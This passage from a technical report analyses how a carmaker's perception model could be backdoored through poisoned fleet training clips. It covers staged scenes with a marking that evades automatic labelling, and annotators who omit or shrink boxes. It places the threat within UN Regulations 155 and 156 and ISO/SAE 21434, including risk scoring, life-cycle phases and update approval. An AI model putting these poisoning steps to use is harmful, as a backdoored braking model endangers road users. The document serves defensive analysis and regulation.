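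The wide reading relies on paragraph 7.3.3, which requires the maker to consider interactions with any external systems and "any other relevant risk" in addition to those in Annex 5. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(b) similarly requires the CSMS processes to cover "other relevant threats". The Regulation also defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. The definition doesn't require a break-in. Annex 5 describes Part A as a baseline.

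The text supports the wide reading better, because the words about other relevant risks would have no purpose if Annex 5 were complete. Even under the narrow reading, a maker could leave out only the staged scene and, less plausibly, the labelling supplier. An employee who edits clips, an intruder who changes labels and an owner who tampers with the car's recording software all manipulate data on an electronic system, so the maker would still have to list them.

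The UN bodies responsible for the Regulation have tended toward the same view. Under the Italian ministry's guidelines, which are based on the UN's interpretation document, a maker is expected to have processes that consider all probable sources of risk, including dependencies external to the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records the conclusions of a workshop on the Regulation, which the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles noted in September 2022. One conclusion was that Annex 5 should not become the primary focus or a checklist, because this might make the requirements less effective.

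Examiners may still use Annex 5 as a checklist. Under the Italian guidelines, they refer to it when they assess the maker's risk assessment, and they pay particular attention to it when they choose which physical tests to repeat. A threat with no number in the annex is therefore easy to overlook. A maker could reduce this problem by giving poisoned fleet data its own line in the assessment, citing paragraph 7.3.3 as the reason, and referring to entries 1.1 to 1.3, 20.4 and 32.1 for the routes they cover.

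Once the risk is in the assessment, paragraph 7.3.4 requires the maker to apply the relevant mitigations from Annex 5, or to find another appropriate one if a listed mitigation is "not relevant or not sufficient". Access control is clearly not sufficient against staged scenes, so a maker that lists staged scenes as a threat cannot cite only its server security. However, the Italian guidelines accept that a maker may rate a threat from Annex 5 as "not relevant" or its risk as negligible, and then argue that no mitigation is necessary. A maker could presumably do the same for a threat outside the annex, and whether it has to do anything would then depend on the rating.

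Another UN body, a working group on artificial intelligence in vehicles, already lists data poisoning as a risk. The United Kingdom, speaking also for Germany, proposed the group in March 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group*, approval authorities and their technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI systems. A document from the group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes data poisoning among the risks of data management and gives example practices for handling each risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had a consolidated draft of its reference document by 24 April 2026. The group plans to produce guidance on good practice, so the document will not add an entry to Annex 5.

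The United Kingdom proposed changes to Annex 5 in the same week, to cover what it calls operator risks. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155: Proposal on operator risks* (2026) lists spoofed messages, code injection, denial of service, viruses and several similar threats, but does not mention training data.

### A threat analysis of the 200 clips

Most makers would carry out the risk assessment as a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434. The definitions below come from the standard itself, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021). The rating scales come from *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a study of physical attacks on car electronics that reproduces the standard's example values.

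The analysis starts with an asset, an object that has value and at least one property worth protecting. In the example, the asset is the perception model and the property is its integrity. The definition of integrity needs to cover the model's behaviour, for example that it detects vehicles regardless of what is stuck to them. If integrity means only that the weights in the car match the weights the maker signed, the poisoned model meets the definition and the team will miss the poisoning.

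The training set, which is stored on back-end servers, is also an asset. The ISO/SAE standard allows analysts to consider such servers but excludes them from its scope, whereas Regulation 155 requires the maker to consider interactions with external systems. A maker could therefore follow the standard exactly and still submit, as evidence for paragraph 7.3.3, an analysis that omits the servers holding the clips and labels.

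The damage scenario comes next. It is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. In this case, a car approaches a stationary vehicle that has the marking, the car's emergency braking doesn't respond, and people in one or both vehicles are injured or killed.

The threat scenario describes how the asset could be compromised to cause this damage. Breier and Hou recommend naming the violated property here and leaving the technique for later. In the example, the scenario would be that the model's vehicle detection loses integrity for vehicles with a marking that the attacker knows. If the team wrote "data poisoning" instead, it would need a separate scenario for someone who replaces the finished weights, although the consequence is the same.

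An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario. The definition does not require unauthorised access, so staging a scene qualifies. For example, the attacker finds a marking that makes the maker's automatic labelling miss a vehicle, puts it on some cars, and provokes events that participating cars will record. The maker selects the clips, trains on them and releases the model. Later the attacker, or anyone else who has learned about the marking, leaves a marked vehicle in a traffic lane.

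The altered car, the maker's servers and the labelling supplier are further paths to the same scenario. Breier and Hou point out that analysts easily overlook owners as attackers. An owner's attack on their own car affects other road users if the owner's clips change how other people's cars brake, but it looks like a private matter under the standard, which rates harm to road users.

The team rates safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately, each on a scale from negligible to severe. A collision that can kill people is rated severe for safety. The rating stays severe even if an attentive driver might brake in time, because that only makes the collision less likely.

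### Scoring the staged scene twice

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate attack feasibility. Its most detailed example, the attack-potential approach, assigns points for five kinds of difficulty and adds them up. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
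| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

For the staged scene, two factors are fairly easy to rate. Equipment is "standard", since the attacker needs cars and stickers. The window of opportunity is "easy", because anyone can use the roads, though the attacker still has to meet participating cars. The other three factors depend on assumptions that nobody outside the maker can check, and the maker may not be able to check them either.

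A pessimistic analyst assumes that somebody has already published a marking that confuses automatic labelling. A proficient person could then copy it, learn from the maker's announcements which events trigger a recording, and stage enough of them within a month. An optimistic analyst assumes that an expert would have to develop the marking, obtain confidential information about how the maker selects and labels clips, and work for more than six months.

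| Factor | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 19 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 33 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

So the feasibility rating moves from very low to high without any change to the car, the servers or the attack. The standard combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, for example with a matrix. When impact is severe, its example matrix gives a risk of 2 for very low feasibility, as Breier and Hou report. Low feasibility gives 3, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), and high feasibility gives the maximum of 5. A maker could plausibly retain a risk of 2 without further action, but could hardly do the same with a risk of 5.

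Elapsed time has the largest effect. If the pessimistic analyst changes only this factor, from one month to six, the sum rises from 8 to 21 and the feasibility falls from high to low. Changing only the expertise to expert raises the sum to 11, which leaves the feasibility high, and changing only the knowledge to confidential raises it to 15, which lowers the feasibility to medium. The time an attacker needs depends mainly on how many clips it takes to plant a backdoor and how many of the staged clips the maker keeps. Published experiments have not established how many clips it takes with driving footage, but the maker knows its own selection rules, so it could at least estimate how many staged clips it would keep.

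It is also unclear whether the time factor should include waiting. According to Breier and Hou, the factor covers finding the weakness and developing and applying the attack. Suppose the attacker stages every scene within a month and then waits four months for the maker's next release. If the analyst counts the wait, the attack falls in the six-month class and its feasibility drops to low. But waiting takes no effort, so it would be more sensible to leave it out and record that choice.

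Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on hardware. In one of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse disturbs the chip while it checks an update, and the attack gets all four feasibility ratings depending on who carries it out. The sum is 27 (very low) for the first attacker, who has to work out the position and timing of the pulse, and 11 (high) for someone who copies the published method on a unit bought from the parts market. It is 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger with brief access to the car.

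They propose rating hardware attacks by the effort a follower needs, unless there is evidence that each new target requires the full effort again. Poisoning is somewhat different, because a marking that works on one maker's data may fail on another's. A maker that relies on this difference should test it by trying published markings on its own labelling system and training process.

The standard's two other example approaches are simpler but don't solve the problem. One considers only how the attacker reaches the target and rates network attacks high and physical attacks very low. The staged scene has features of both, since the attacker has to be at the roadside but the clips reach the maker over a network. The other approach borrows the exploitability score $E$ from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for rating software flaws:

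$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

Here $V$ stands for the route of access, $C$ for the complexity of the attack, $P$ for the privileges it requires and $U$ for whether a user has to act. Any score up to 1.05 means very low feasibility, and Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can never score above 0.91. An analyst who rates the staged scene as a complex attack that requires no privileges or user action gets 0.52 for physical access and about 2.2 for network access. The result therefore depends on which type of access the analyst chooses, although neither category was designed for an attacker who stages a scene by parking a car.

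Even an optimistic score for staging would not settle the rating of the whole threat scenario, because the standard's example uses the highest feasibility among the paths that lead to the same scenario. The labelling supplier is another such path. Suppose that an annotator with proficient skills (3 points) omits boxes over a month (4), follows restricted labelling instructions (3), has moderate opportunity because colleagues label most of the clips (4), and uses a standard computer (0). The sum is 14, which is medium feasibility. The risk on the example matrix would then be 4 instead of 2, however difficult staging may be.

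The last step is treatment, for which the standard offers four options. The maker could avoid the risk by keeping customers' clips out of the training of any model that controls braking, but it would lose much of the benefit of collecting them. It could share some of the risk with the labelling supplier by contract, although this wouldn't prevent a collision. It could retain the risk and record its reasons, but for a severe impact it would need strong evidence that attack feasibility is low to comply with paragraph 7.3.4. The fourth option, reducing the risk, is the most realistic.

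Comparing labels with radar data is one way to reduce the risk. If the check works, omitting boxes no longer succeeds, and the person staging scenes needs a clean-label attack, which might take an expert up to six months. With public knowledge, easy opportunity and standard equipment, the ratings add up to 24, so the feasibility is low and the risk is 3. An annotator could respond by shrinking boxes instead, as researchers have done in an attack on lidar detection, so the check should also compare box sizes.

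The maker should not claim these points until it has tested the control, for example by inserting its own manipulated clips and counting how many the check detects. Breier and Hou apply a similar rule to hardware, under which the analyst gives no credit for an implementation's supposed resistance until the required evidence exists. Applying this rule to training data would make TARAs less dependent on the analyst's subjective judgment.

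Doubts about the scoring method extend beyond poisoning. Breier and Hou cite industry work that found attack-potential ratings inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. They also cite an earlier study by Schröder and Breier of attacks on machine-learning models for automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. Researchers have nonetheless used the standard for perception. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), for example, used it to classify attacks on vehicle cameras. An auditor who receives a single feasibility rating for poisoned data should ask for the points behind it and for the rating that would result if the elapsed time were one class shorter.

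### Joining the threat analysis to the hazard analysis

A carmaker normally analyses accidental failures separately, using the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. The HARA rates each hazard by the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and the controllability (whether a driver could still prevent the harm). These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how rigorous the engineering has to be. A carmaker could leave a poisoned model out of both the threat analysis and the HARA, because security staff might consider it a detection error and safety staff might consider it an attack.

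*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes analysing hazards and threats in one workflow. A team defines the item once for both analyses, examines what it does and in which situations, and identifies the assets an attacker might target. It then lists hazards and threat scenarios side by side, and assesses and classifies the risks from each. Finally, it derives safety goals from the hazards, and treatments from the threats.

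The researchers' example is a camera-based perception module in a car that drives itself at least some of the time (SAE Level 3 or above). The module receives images and passes a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene to the planning software. They considered five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new scenes, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that are hard to explain, physically implausible outputs, and lack of robustness against manipulated inputs.

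Poisoned training data falls under the last of these. An attacker uploads manipulated images into a training dataset so that the network behaves wrongly in specific contexts. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of this attack as high, citing "easy injection", and the resulting risk as high. Their treatment is to monitor the integrity of the dataset. They rate the feasibility of using a sticker to make a trained network mistake a vehicle for empty road as medium, because the attacker has to be physically close.

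"Easy injection" suits a carmaker's fleet less well than a public dataset that anyone can add to, since fleet uploads normally come from authenticated cars. The researchers say they based their ratings on their own judgement rather than on incident data or the views of several experts. Monitoring integrity is an ambiguous treatment, since it could mean only checksums, which don't detect staged clips.

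The researchers identified six assets but analysed only three: the integrity of sensor data, the network's behaviour and the network's outputs. They excluded the model update and training pipeline because the weaknesses of neural networks do not directly affect it. That is defensible for a study of those weaknesses, but poisoned images reach the network through this pipeline. A manufacturer that copied the example would list poisoning as a threat without analysing the data selection, labelling and access rights that determine whether it succeeds.

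The listed hazards do not include poisoning. The hazard under lack of robustness is misclassification caused by crafted inputs, and the safety goal covers manipulation of sensor inputs or the environment. No safety goal covers training data. For the running example, a team would have to add one, such as requiring the model to detect vehicles regardless of their markings, which would give the safety engineers something specific to test.

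The joint workflow could still correct a mistake a hazard analysis might make on its own. Few drivers will ever approach a stationary car with one particular sticker, so safety engineers who treated the marking as part of the situation might rate the exposure as very low. That rating assumes that marked cars turn up by chance, whereas in the threat analysis the attacker chooses where to leave one.

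## Which life-cycle phase the attack belongs to

A threat analysis can describe the attack without settling which team has to deal with it. Carmakers often divide cybersecurity work by life-cycle phase, with developers responsible for a system until its release and operations staff responsible afterwards. The running example fits this division badly because the attacker may act on a public road, the maker trains a model on the clips in its data centre, and the harm occurs in a customer's car, perhaps years later.

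### Two ways of dividing a vehicle's life

The phases in Regulation 155 apply to the vehicle type, not its software. In the Official Journal of the European Union text, the development phase is "the period before a vehicle type is type approved". The production phase lasts as long as the manufacturer builds the type, and the post-production phase follows until the last vehicle of that type reaches the end of its life. Retraining a perception model for a car already on sale therefore falls in the production or post-production phase, even though the work is software development.

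According to GlobalAutoRegs, at one session of the negotiations Germany and the Netherlands asked for all three phases, and the carmakers' association OICA described the difficulty of covering cars after production ends. The debate seems to have been about old cars rather than new software. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) explains that this focus is no longer enough because makers have to keep improving automated cars after production, whereas development of a conventional car was nearly finished by then.

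One retrained model can also be in all three phases at once. A maker might train it for a car it has stopped building, a car it still builds and a car awaiting approval. The clips and the weights would be the same for all three.

ISO/SAE 21434 groups its clauses by activity rather than by period. The middle column below condenses the summaries in ISO/SAE's introduction to the standard. The right-hand column shows where in the life cycle the UN's interpretation document for Regulation 155 places each clause, as reproduced in the Italian guidelines.

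| Clause | What it covers | Phase in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, Continual cybersecurity activities | Information for ongoing risk assessments; vulnerability management until the end of cybersecurity support | Post-production |
| 9, Concept | Risks, goals and requirements for an item | Development |
| 10, Product development | Specifications; implementing and verifying requirements | Development |
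| 11, Cybersecurity validation | Validation of the item at vehicle level | Development |
| 12, Production | Manufacturing and assembly | Production |
| 13, Operations and maintenance | Incident response and updates | Post-production |
| 14, End of cybersecurity support and decommissioning | Considerations for both | Post-production |

If the right-hand column is read literally, only the clause on manufacturing covers a car that is on the road while its type is still in production. The interpretation document avoids this problem elsewhere. It says that a vehicle's use begins during the production phase of its type, and that makers should monitor vehicles in both the production and post-production phases. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which describes a draft of the standard, adds to the confusion by assigning product development to "production" and manufacturing to "post-production".

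Clause 13 of ISO/SAE 21434 puts updates among the post-development phases, but the work of making an update falls under the standard's ordinary development requirements. The standard covers systems whose "development or modification" began after its publication, and a retrained model modifies a system. Clause 13 also contains too little to govern that work alone. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source vehicle software project, lists one requirement on updates and 13 on product development in its clause list, *ISO/SAE 21434:2021(E)*. ISO 24089, the standard for software updates, doesn't cover the work either, because its scope excludes developing software for vehicle functions (ISO, 2023), which includes training a perception model.

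The UN's interpretation document gives similar guidance for some older vehicles. If a type gained approval before July 2024 and its architecture predates the maker's CSMS, later updates that extend the approval should follow the development-phase processes as far as possible. Updates to newer types should presumably meet at least the same standard.

The choice of phase matters most for testing. The interpretation document lists penetration tests, vulnerability scans and functional tests, including negative cases, for the development phase. For the production phase, it lists checks that the finished product matches its specification and has its security controls switched on. A maker that tested a retrained model only as a production item would confirm that the car contains the intended model, but would not find out whether that model had been poisoned. The document lists no tests for the post-production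 phase, although it calls for makers to validate that security measures remain effective until the last vehicle's end of life.

Regulation 155 and the standard also stop at different points. Vulnerability management under clause 8 of the standard ends with cybersecurity support, which may be well before the last car is scrapped. The German automotive industry association VDA, in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025), considers support until the end of life practically impossible. It wants Regulation 155 to include an end-of-support date set by the maker, followed only by passive product monitoring. An attacker who knows that date could wait until it passes to use a backdoor, since backdoors don't expire. The VDA would let support periods differ between categories of components, and its example has a separate category for those that directly influence safety, which would presumably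 include a model that controls braking. The amendment to Regulation 155 that the UN working party adopted in September 2026 clarifies the Regulation's scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and does not address the VDA's request for an end-of-support date.

### The example on both timelines

Suppose the maker's car already has type approval and its production will end in June 2028. The attacker stages the scenes in January 2027, and the maker releases its next perception model in June 2027.

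| Date | Event | Regulation 155 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Customers' cars film the marked vehicles | Production | Operations and maintenance, for the cars that film |
| April 2027 | The maker labels the clips and trains the model | Production | Product development, although the servers are outside the standard's scope |
| May 2027 | The maker tests the model | Production | Verification under clause 10, validation under clause 11 |
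| June 2027 | Cars install the update, and new cars leave the factory with it | Production | Operations and maintenance; for the new cars, production |
| August 2028 | A car fails to brake for a marked vehicle | Post-production | Operations and maintenance, or the period after support if the maker has ended it |

Under Regulation 155, everything through the release happens in the same phase, so knowing the phase doesn't help anyone decide who should act. Under the standard, the attack starts in operations, passes through development and returns to operations. If an annotator had omitted the boxes in April instead, the attack would have started in development. An attack path can run through several phases, so a maker doesn't have to assign it to just one. In practice, though, someone has to be responsible for the problem, and three groups in a company could each describe it in their own terms.

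### Attack, defect or supply-chain compromise

The choice of phase has limited legal consequences because, according to the interpretation document, the process requirements in paragraph 7.2.2.2 apply in all three phases unless they state otherwise. A manufacturer must therefore carry out both risk assessment and monitoring, whether it calls the problem operational or a defect. But the choice does affect which staff act, when they start and what they look for.

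Security operations staff would probably place the attack in the operational phase, because the clips came from cars in use and the harm occurs on the road. This classification leads to incident response, a deadline for mitigation and an entry in the maker's regular report to the authority. But these duties don't begin until somebody notices an attack, and if the scene was staged, nobody has broken into a car and there is no intrusion to notice.

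The standard defines an incident as a "situation in the field that can involve vulnerability exploitation". This arguably covers a staged scene, which takes place on the road and exploits a weakness in the labelling. It does not cover an employee who deletes the same 200 boxes in the data centre, because that does not happen in the field. In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) object that the definition excludes incidents during development if "in the field" means during operations. They propose to define an incident as an event that violates product cybersecurity, product safety or the organisation's cybersecurity policy. That would cover the employee, but it might not cover the staged scene until a car had failed to detect a vehicle, because putting a sticker on one's own car doesn't violate company policy.

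Machine-learning and safety engineers would more naturally see a development-time defect, because the model has learned something false from its training data. The standard partly supports this view. It defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and its examples include flaws in a process or procedure. A labelling process that repeatedly misses vehicles with a certain marking would count as a weakness.

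Treating the problem this way means the maker must specify, verify and validate the corrected model. Clause 11 requires validation at vehicle level, so a supplier's test of the network alone would not be enough. Eclipse S-CORE, for example, leaves that clause to the company that integrates the system. The maker is less clearly required to repeat the TARA. Grimm and colleagues note that the standard applies the TARA in the concept phase and mentions only in a side note that threat scenarios can be updated later. Regulation 155 is a firmer basis for repeating it, because it requires a current risk assessment. The Italian guidelines list technical changes to the vehicle type and new threat information among the reasons to update that assessment.

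Calling the attack a "defect" leaves out the attacker. An engineer who finds the missing boxes will restore them, retrain the model and confirm that it now detects marked vehicles. This repairs the model, but nobody has asked who supplied the clips, whether older training sets contain the same marking, or whether another marking is already on its way into the next set. The maker might also leave the case out of its report to the authority, because that report doesn't cover defects.

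Purchasing staff and supplier-security specialists might call the attack a supply-chain compromise in which the product supplied is data. That description fits the labelling contractor and the cloud host well. The interpretation document lists cloud providers among the service providers whose risks the maker has to manage, and it allows the maker to require validation or testing as evidence. It also says that makers will find it difficult to impose requirements further down the chain than their suppliers' own suppliers. If a labelling company hands work to a subcontractor that hires freelancers, the freelancers could be beyond that point.

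Classifying the attack as a supply-chain attack helps very little against staged scenes. A car owner who consents to uploads is a source of data but hardly a contracted supplier, and a cybersecurity clause in 500,000 agreements would not improve the clips customers upload. The person who stages a scene with a sticker has no relationship with the maker. The supplier rules are still useful in one way, because paragraph 7.2.2.5 also covers the maker's own sub-organisations, and the interpretation document suggests delegating requirements to the relevant departments. A maker can therefore give its data department written security duties, as it would an outside firm.

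The development classification is the best default of the three, provided the developers assume an attacker may be involved. It is the only one that leads to a new threat analysis and a retest regardless of how the manipulated data got in, and both can happen before the model reaches a car. Incident response should start as soon as anyone finds signs of manipulation, and supplier controls should apply wherever there is a supplier.

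A maker that retrains every month can reasonably object to repeating the whole TARA each time. A full reassessment makes sense when the maker adds a source of clips, changes its selection rules, replaces the automatic labeller or hires a new contractor. For a routine retraining, a short recorded check that none of these has changed should be enough. The retest is still needed every time, because each training run produces new weights and the previous model's results don't carry over.

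### Who would notice, and what they should pass on

Suppose the maker has competent staff in both operations and data engineering. The operations team watches vehicle logs for intrusions and sees nothing unusual in January. In April a data engineer, who treats the clips as engineering data, re-labels a sample, finds four of the missing boxes and corrects them as labelling errors. The other 196 clips go into training.

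In August 2028 a driver complains that the car didn't brake. The operations team checks the car, finds no intrusion and passes the complaint to the developers, who record a missed detection and add the scene to the list of difficult cases for the next training run. Both teams have followed a sensible procedure, but neither has considered that their findings might be related.

The data engineer could have used the threat analysis to connect them, but may never have seen it. Grimm and colleagues report that companies treat TARA results as sensitive and that sharing them can be a problem even within one organisation, when different teams own different parts. They propose a TARA management process that runs throughout a vehicle's life, controls who may see which results, and takes in findings from update development, vulnerability handling and incident handling. If a finding matches a known attack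 path, the team revises the ratings. If it matches none, the team has overlooked a threat. The researchers base the proposal on their experience in industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, but they don't report trying it.

For fleet retraining, the hand-over would have to work in both directions. The data team should report suspicious patterns in clips and labels to the security team before correcting them, and should keep the original files. Such reports fit the standard's category of "cybersecurity information", which covers information whose relevance nobody has yet determined. The maker sorts this information by criteria defined in advance, which the standard calls "triggers" (a third meaning of the word). One criterion could be that the same unusual marking appears in three or more clips with missing boxes. Under that criterion,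 the four clips in the April sample would go to someone who has read the threat analysis, and scattered errors would stay with the data team.

The operations team should in turn tell the data team which cars show signs of tampering, and since when. The data team could then keep those cars' clips out of training, including clips uploaded before anyone noticed the tampering. This requires a way to link each clip to its car, even if the maker deletes the vehicle identification number on arrival, as BMW does. A pseudonymous identifier would be enough, but privacy staff would need to agree to it, probably with a short retention period and access only for investigations.

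The two teams also need to decide on each release together. The data team would supply the list of clips, the changes since the last training run and any unexplained patterns. The security team would add its open warnings and confirm that the threat analysis still describes the process. Either team should be able to hold the model back until the other has answered its questions. Otherwise, the update would probably go out before anyone had answered the data engineer's report about four odd clips.

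## Deciding whether the retrained model needs a new approval

Once the data and security teams agree to release a retrained model, the maker has to decide whether the approval authority must see it first. Regulation 156 lets the maker decide this, but only through a process that the authority has certified. In the running example, the new model has the same architecture (layers and connections) as the old one but different weights. It feeds an emergency braking function that an authority approved under UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans.

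### Why new weights count as software

A maker cannot treat new weights as data rather than software, even if the program that runs the network stays the same. *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the Regulation, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", in the English wording. It is published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which administers the vehicle Regulations. Weights are digital data in the car's computer, so they meet this definition even though nobody wrote them as instructions.

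A software update is a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. A package of new weights is therefore a software update, whether engineers consider it a new model or new settings for an old one.

The training clips are digital data, but the definition of software does not cover them because they are on the maker's servers and not in the vehicle's control system. The assessment under Regulation 156 starts with the finished package, and the maker can complete it without looking at the training set.

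### The assessment and its records

Paragraph 7.1.1.5 requires the maker to have a process for identifying dependencies between the updated system and other systems. A perception model can have many, because emergency braking, lane keeping and cruise control may all use the same detected objects. Detection tasks also often share many of the network's weights, so a release meant to improve lane detection can change how the model detects vehicles. The maker should list every function that uses the model's output, not only the one it wanted to improve.

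In the next two processes, the maker identifies the target vehicles (7.1.1.6) and confirms before release that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software (7.1.1.7). The compatibility check could matter if some of the cars have an older camera.

Under paragraph 7.1.1.8, the manufacturer must determine whether the update will affect any type-approved system. This includes checking whether it changes the parameters that define the system or those on which the approval was based, as set out in the legislation for each system. A model's weights are parameters in the mathematical sense, but an approval file is more likely to describe the sensors and the speeds at which a function works than to list millions of weights.

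Paragraph 7.1.1.9 is broader. The manufacturer determines whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or inactive at type approval, or changes other functions or parameters defined in legislation. The manufacturer must consider whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval.

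The point about test results matters most for a retrained model. When the technical service tested the emergency braking, the car stopped partly because the weights installed at the time detected the target. The rest of the software may be identical, but those results came from a model the car no longer uses.

The comparison in 7.1.1.9 is with the vehicle as approved, not with the previous release. A maker that retrains every month and accepts a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points in detection each time could lose 6 points over twelve releases without any single release breaking the limit. It would notice this only if it compared each new model with the one in the approved vehicle.

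Under 7.1.1.10, the maker determines whether the update affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe and continued operation, or changes the vehicle's functionality compared with when it was registered. The assessment therefore also covers systems that have no approval of their own. The comparison is with the vehicle at registration rather than at type approval, and these can differ because a customer may register a car years after the type was approved, with a later perception model already installed.

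Paragraph 7.1.2 then requires the maker to record each update's purpose, its target vehicles, the systems it affects and which of those have type approval. The maker must also record the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update, whether the update changes any approval parameter, and whether the maker asked an authority to approve it. The records must confirm that the update was tested, and paragraph 7.1.3.3 requires appropriate processes for that testing. None of the required records concerns training data, so a complete file on the poisoned model could look just like the file on a clean one.

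Under paragraph 9.1.3, the authority periodically validates the maker's processes and decisions afterwards, particularly where the maker chose not to notify it of an update. It may do so by sampling, and the paragraph sets no interval. If the authority followed the usual three-year interval for its production checks, a maker with monthly releases would make 36 decisions between checks. A random sample of six would give each decision a one-in-six chance of review, long after the model had reached the cars.

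### When the RXSWIN changes

For emergency braking, the RXSWIN would be an R152SWIN. The maker defines it, and anyone with suitable equipment can read it through the car's diagnostic socket. Under the original text of Regulation 156, the maker must change it when modifying the relevant software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval.

New weights therefore don't necessarily change the identifier. If the maker concludes that the approval is unaffected, a car with the old model and a car with the poisoned one can show the same R152SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the maker must keep a register of software versions and integrity validation data from before and after each update. An auditor needs this register and the installed software version to tell which model a car has.

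The original text also made RXSWINs optional. A maker that did not store them in the vehicle had to declare the software versions to the authority instead and renew the declaration whenever a declared version changed.

The 01 series of amendments revises these rules. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body responsible for the vehicle Regulations, adopted the amendments in November 2025 with 42 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). No country objected within six months, and since 4 June 2026 the amendments have bound every country that applies Regulation 156 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156*, 2026).

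GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) summarises an early draft that would have made RXSWINs mandatory and let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without them by 2028. The adopted version seems to have kept at least the RXSWIN requirement, since the draft terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026) refer to RXSWIN details "mandated" by the 01 series. The new model certificate for a SUMS names the series, so an auditor can see which version of the rules the assessors applied.

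The scope of the obligation was still under discussion after the amendments took effect. A paper for the UN's informal group on cyber security and software updates, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, offers a broad interpretation. Under it, every type approval the maker assesses when updating registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system. The emergency braking in the example would therefore need an R152SWIN even if the maker concludes that the new weights don't affect it.

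The same paper proposes deleting the repeated declaration of software versions because makers will declare these versions under each individual Regulation. One advantage of the old declaration was that the authority learned of a version change even when the maker saw no effect on approval, though only for vehicles that did not store RXSWINs.

Japan raised further questions, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* lists:

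- May a maker assign an RXSWIN when it extends an approval from the original Regulation to the 01 series?
- Can authorities other than the one that granted the approval get access to the maker's register?
- Can a maker carry out updates that affect approval under a Regulation that does not refer to Annex 7 of R.E.3, the UN's general resolution on the construction of vehicles?

The question about the register would matter if, for example, a poisoned model were found in Japan in a car with a Dutch approval. The Japanese authority could read the RXSWIN but might have to ask the Dutch authority which weights that number corresponded to.

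The question about Annex 7 concerns the running example. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add the reference, and an R152SWIN, to Regulation 152 and several others. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles discussed it in September 2026 and postponed the revised version until its next session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would also apply the new text to earlier versions of Regulation 152, but leave out Regulation 155. There would then be no R155SWIN to change if a retrained model altered the maker's cybersecurity risks.

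At a meeting in February 2026, the carmakers' association OICA doubted the added value of having identifiers in each Regulation and warned of a circular reference with Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). Zastrow (2021) had already listed integrating RXSWINs into the relevant Regulations as a remaining task.

### Two answers for the running example

The maker could reasonably conclude that the new model does not affect the approval. The sensors, the braking strategy and the function's operating speeds are unchanged. No entry in the approval file needs to change, and the maker's tests show that the car detects vehicles at least as well as before. The maker records these reasons, keeps the same R152SWIN and can release the model within days.

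Deciding that the retrained model needs no new approval saves the maker work at first, but nobody outside the company examines the model before it reaches the cars. If the authority later spot-checks the decision and disagrees, the maker has to defend an assessment that it made alone. The authority may withdraw the SUMS certificate or the approval under Regulation 156 if the maker no longer meets the requirements.

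The answer can also affect whether Regulation 156 applies. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU's July 2026 deadline covers only makers whose updates affect approved characteristics of registered cars. A maker that answers "no effect" for every update to an older type could argue that the type needs no approval under Regulation 156, even though it reached those answers without a certified process. An authority should check some of the updates before accepting such an exemption.

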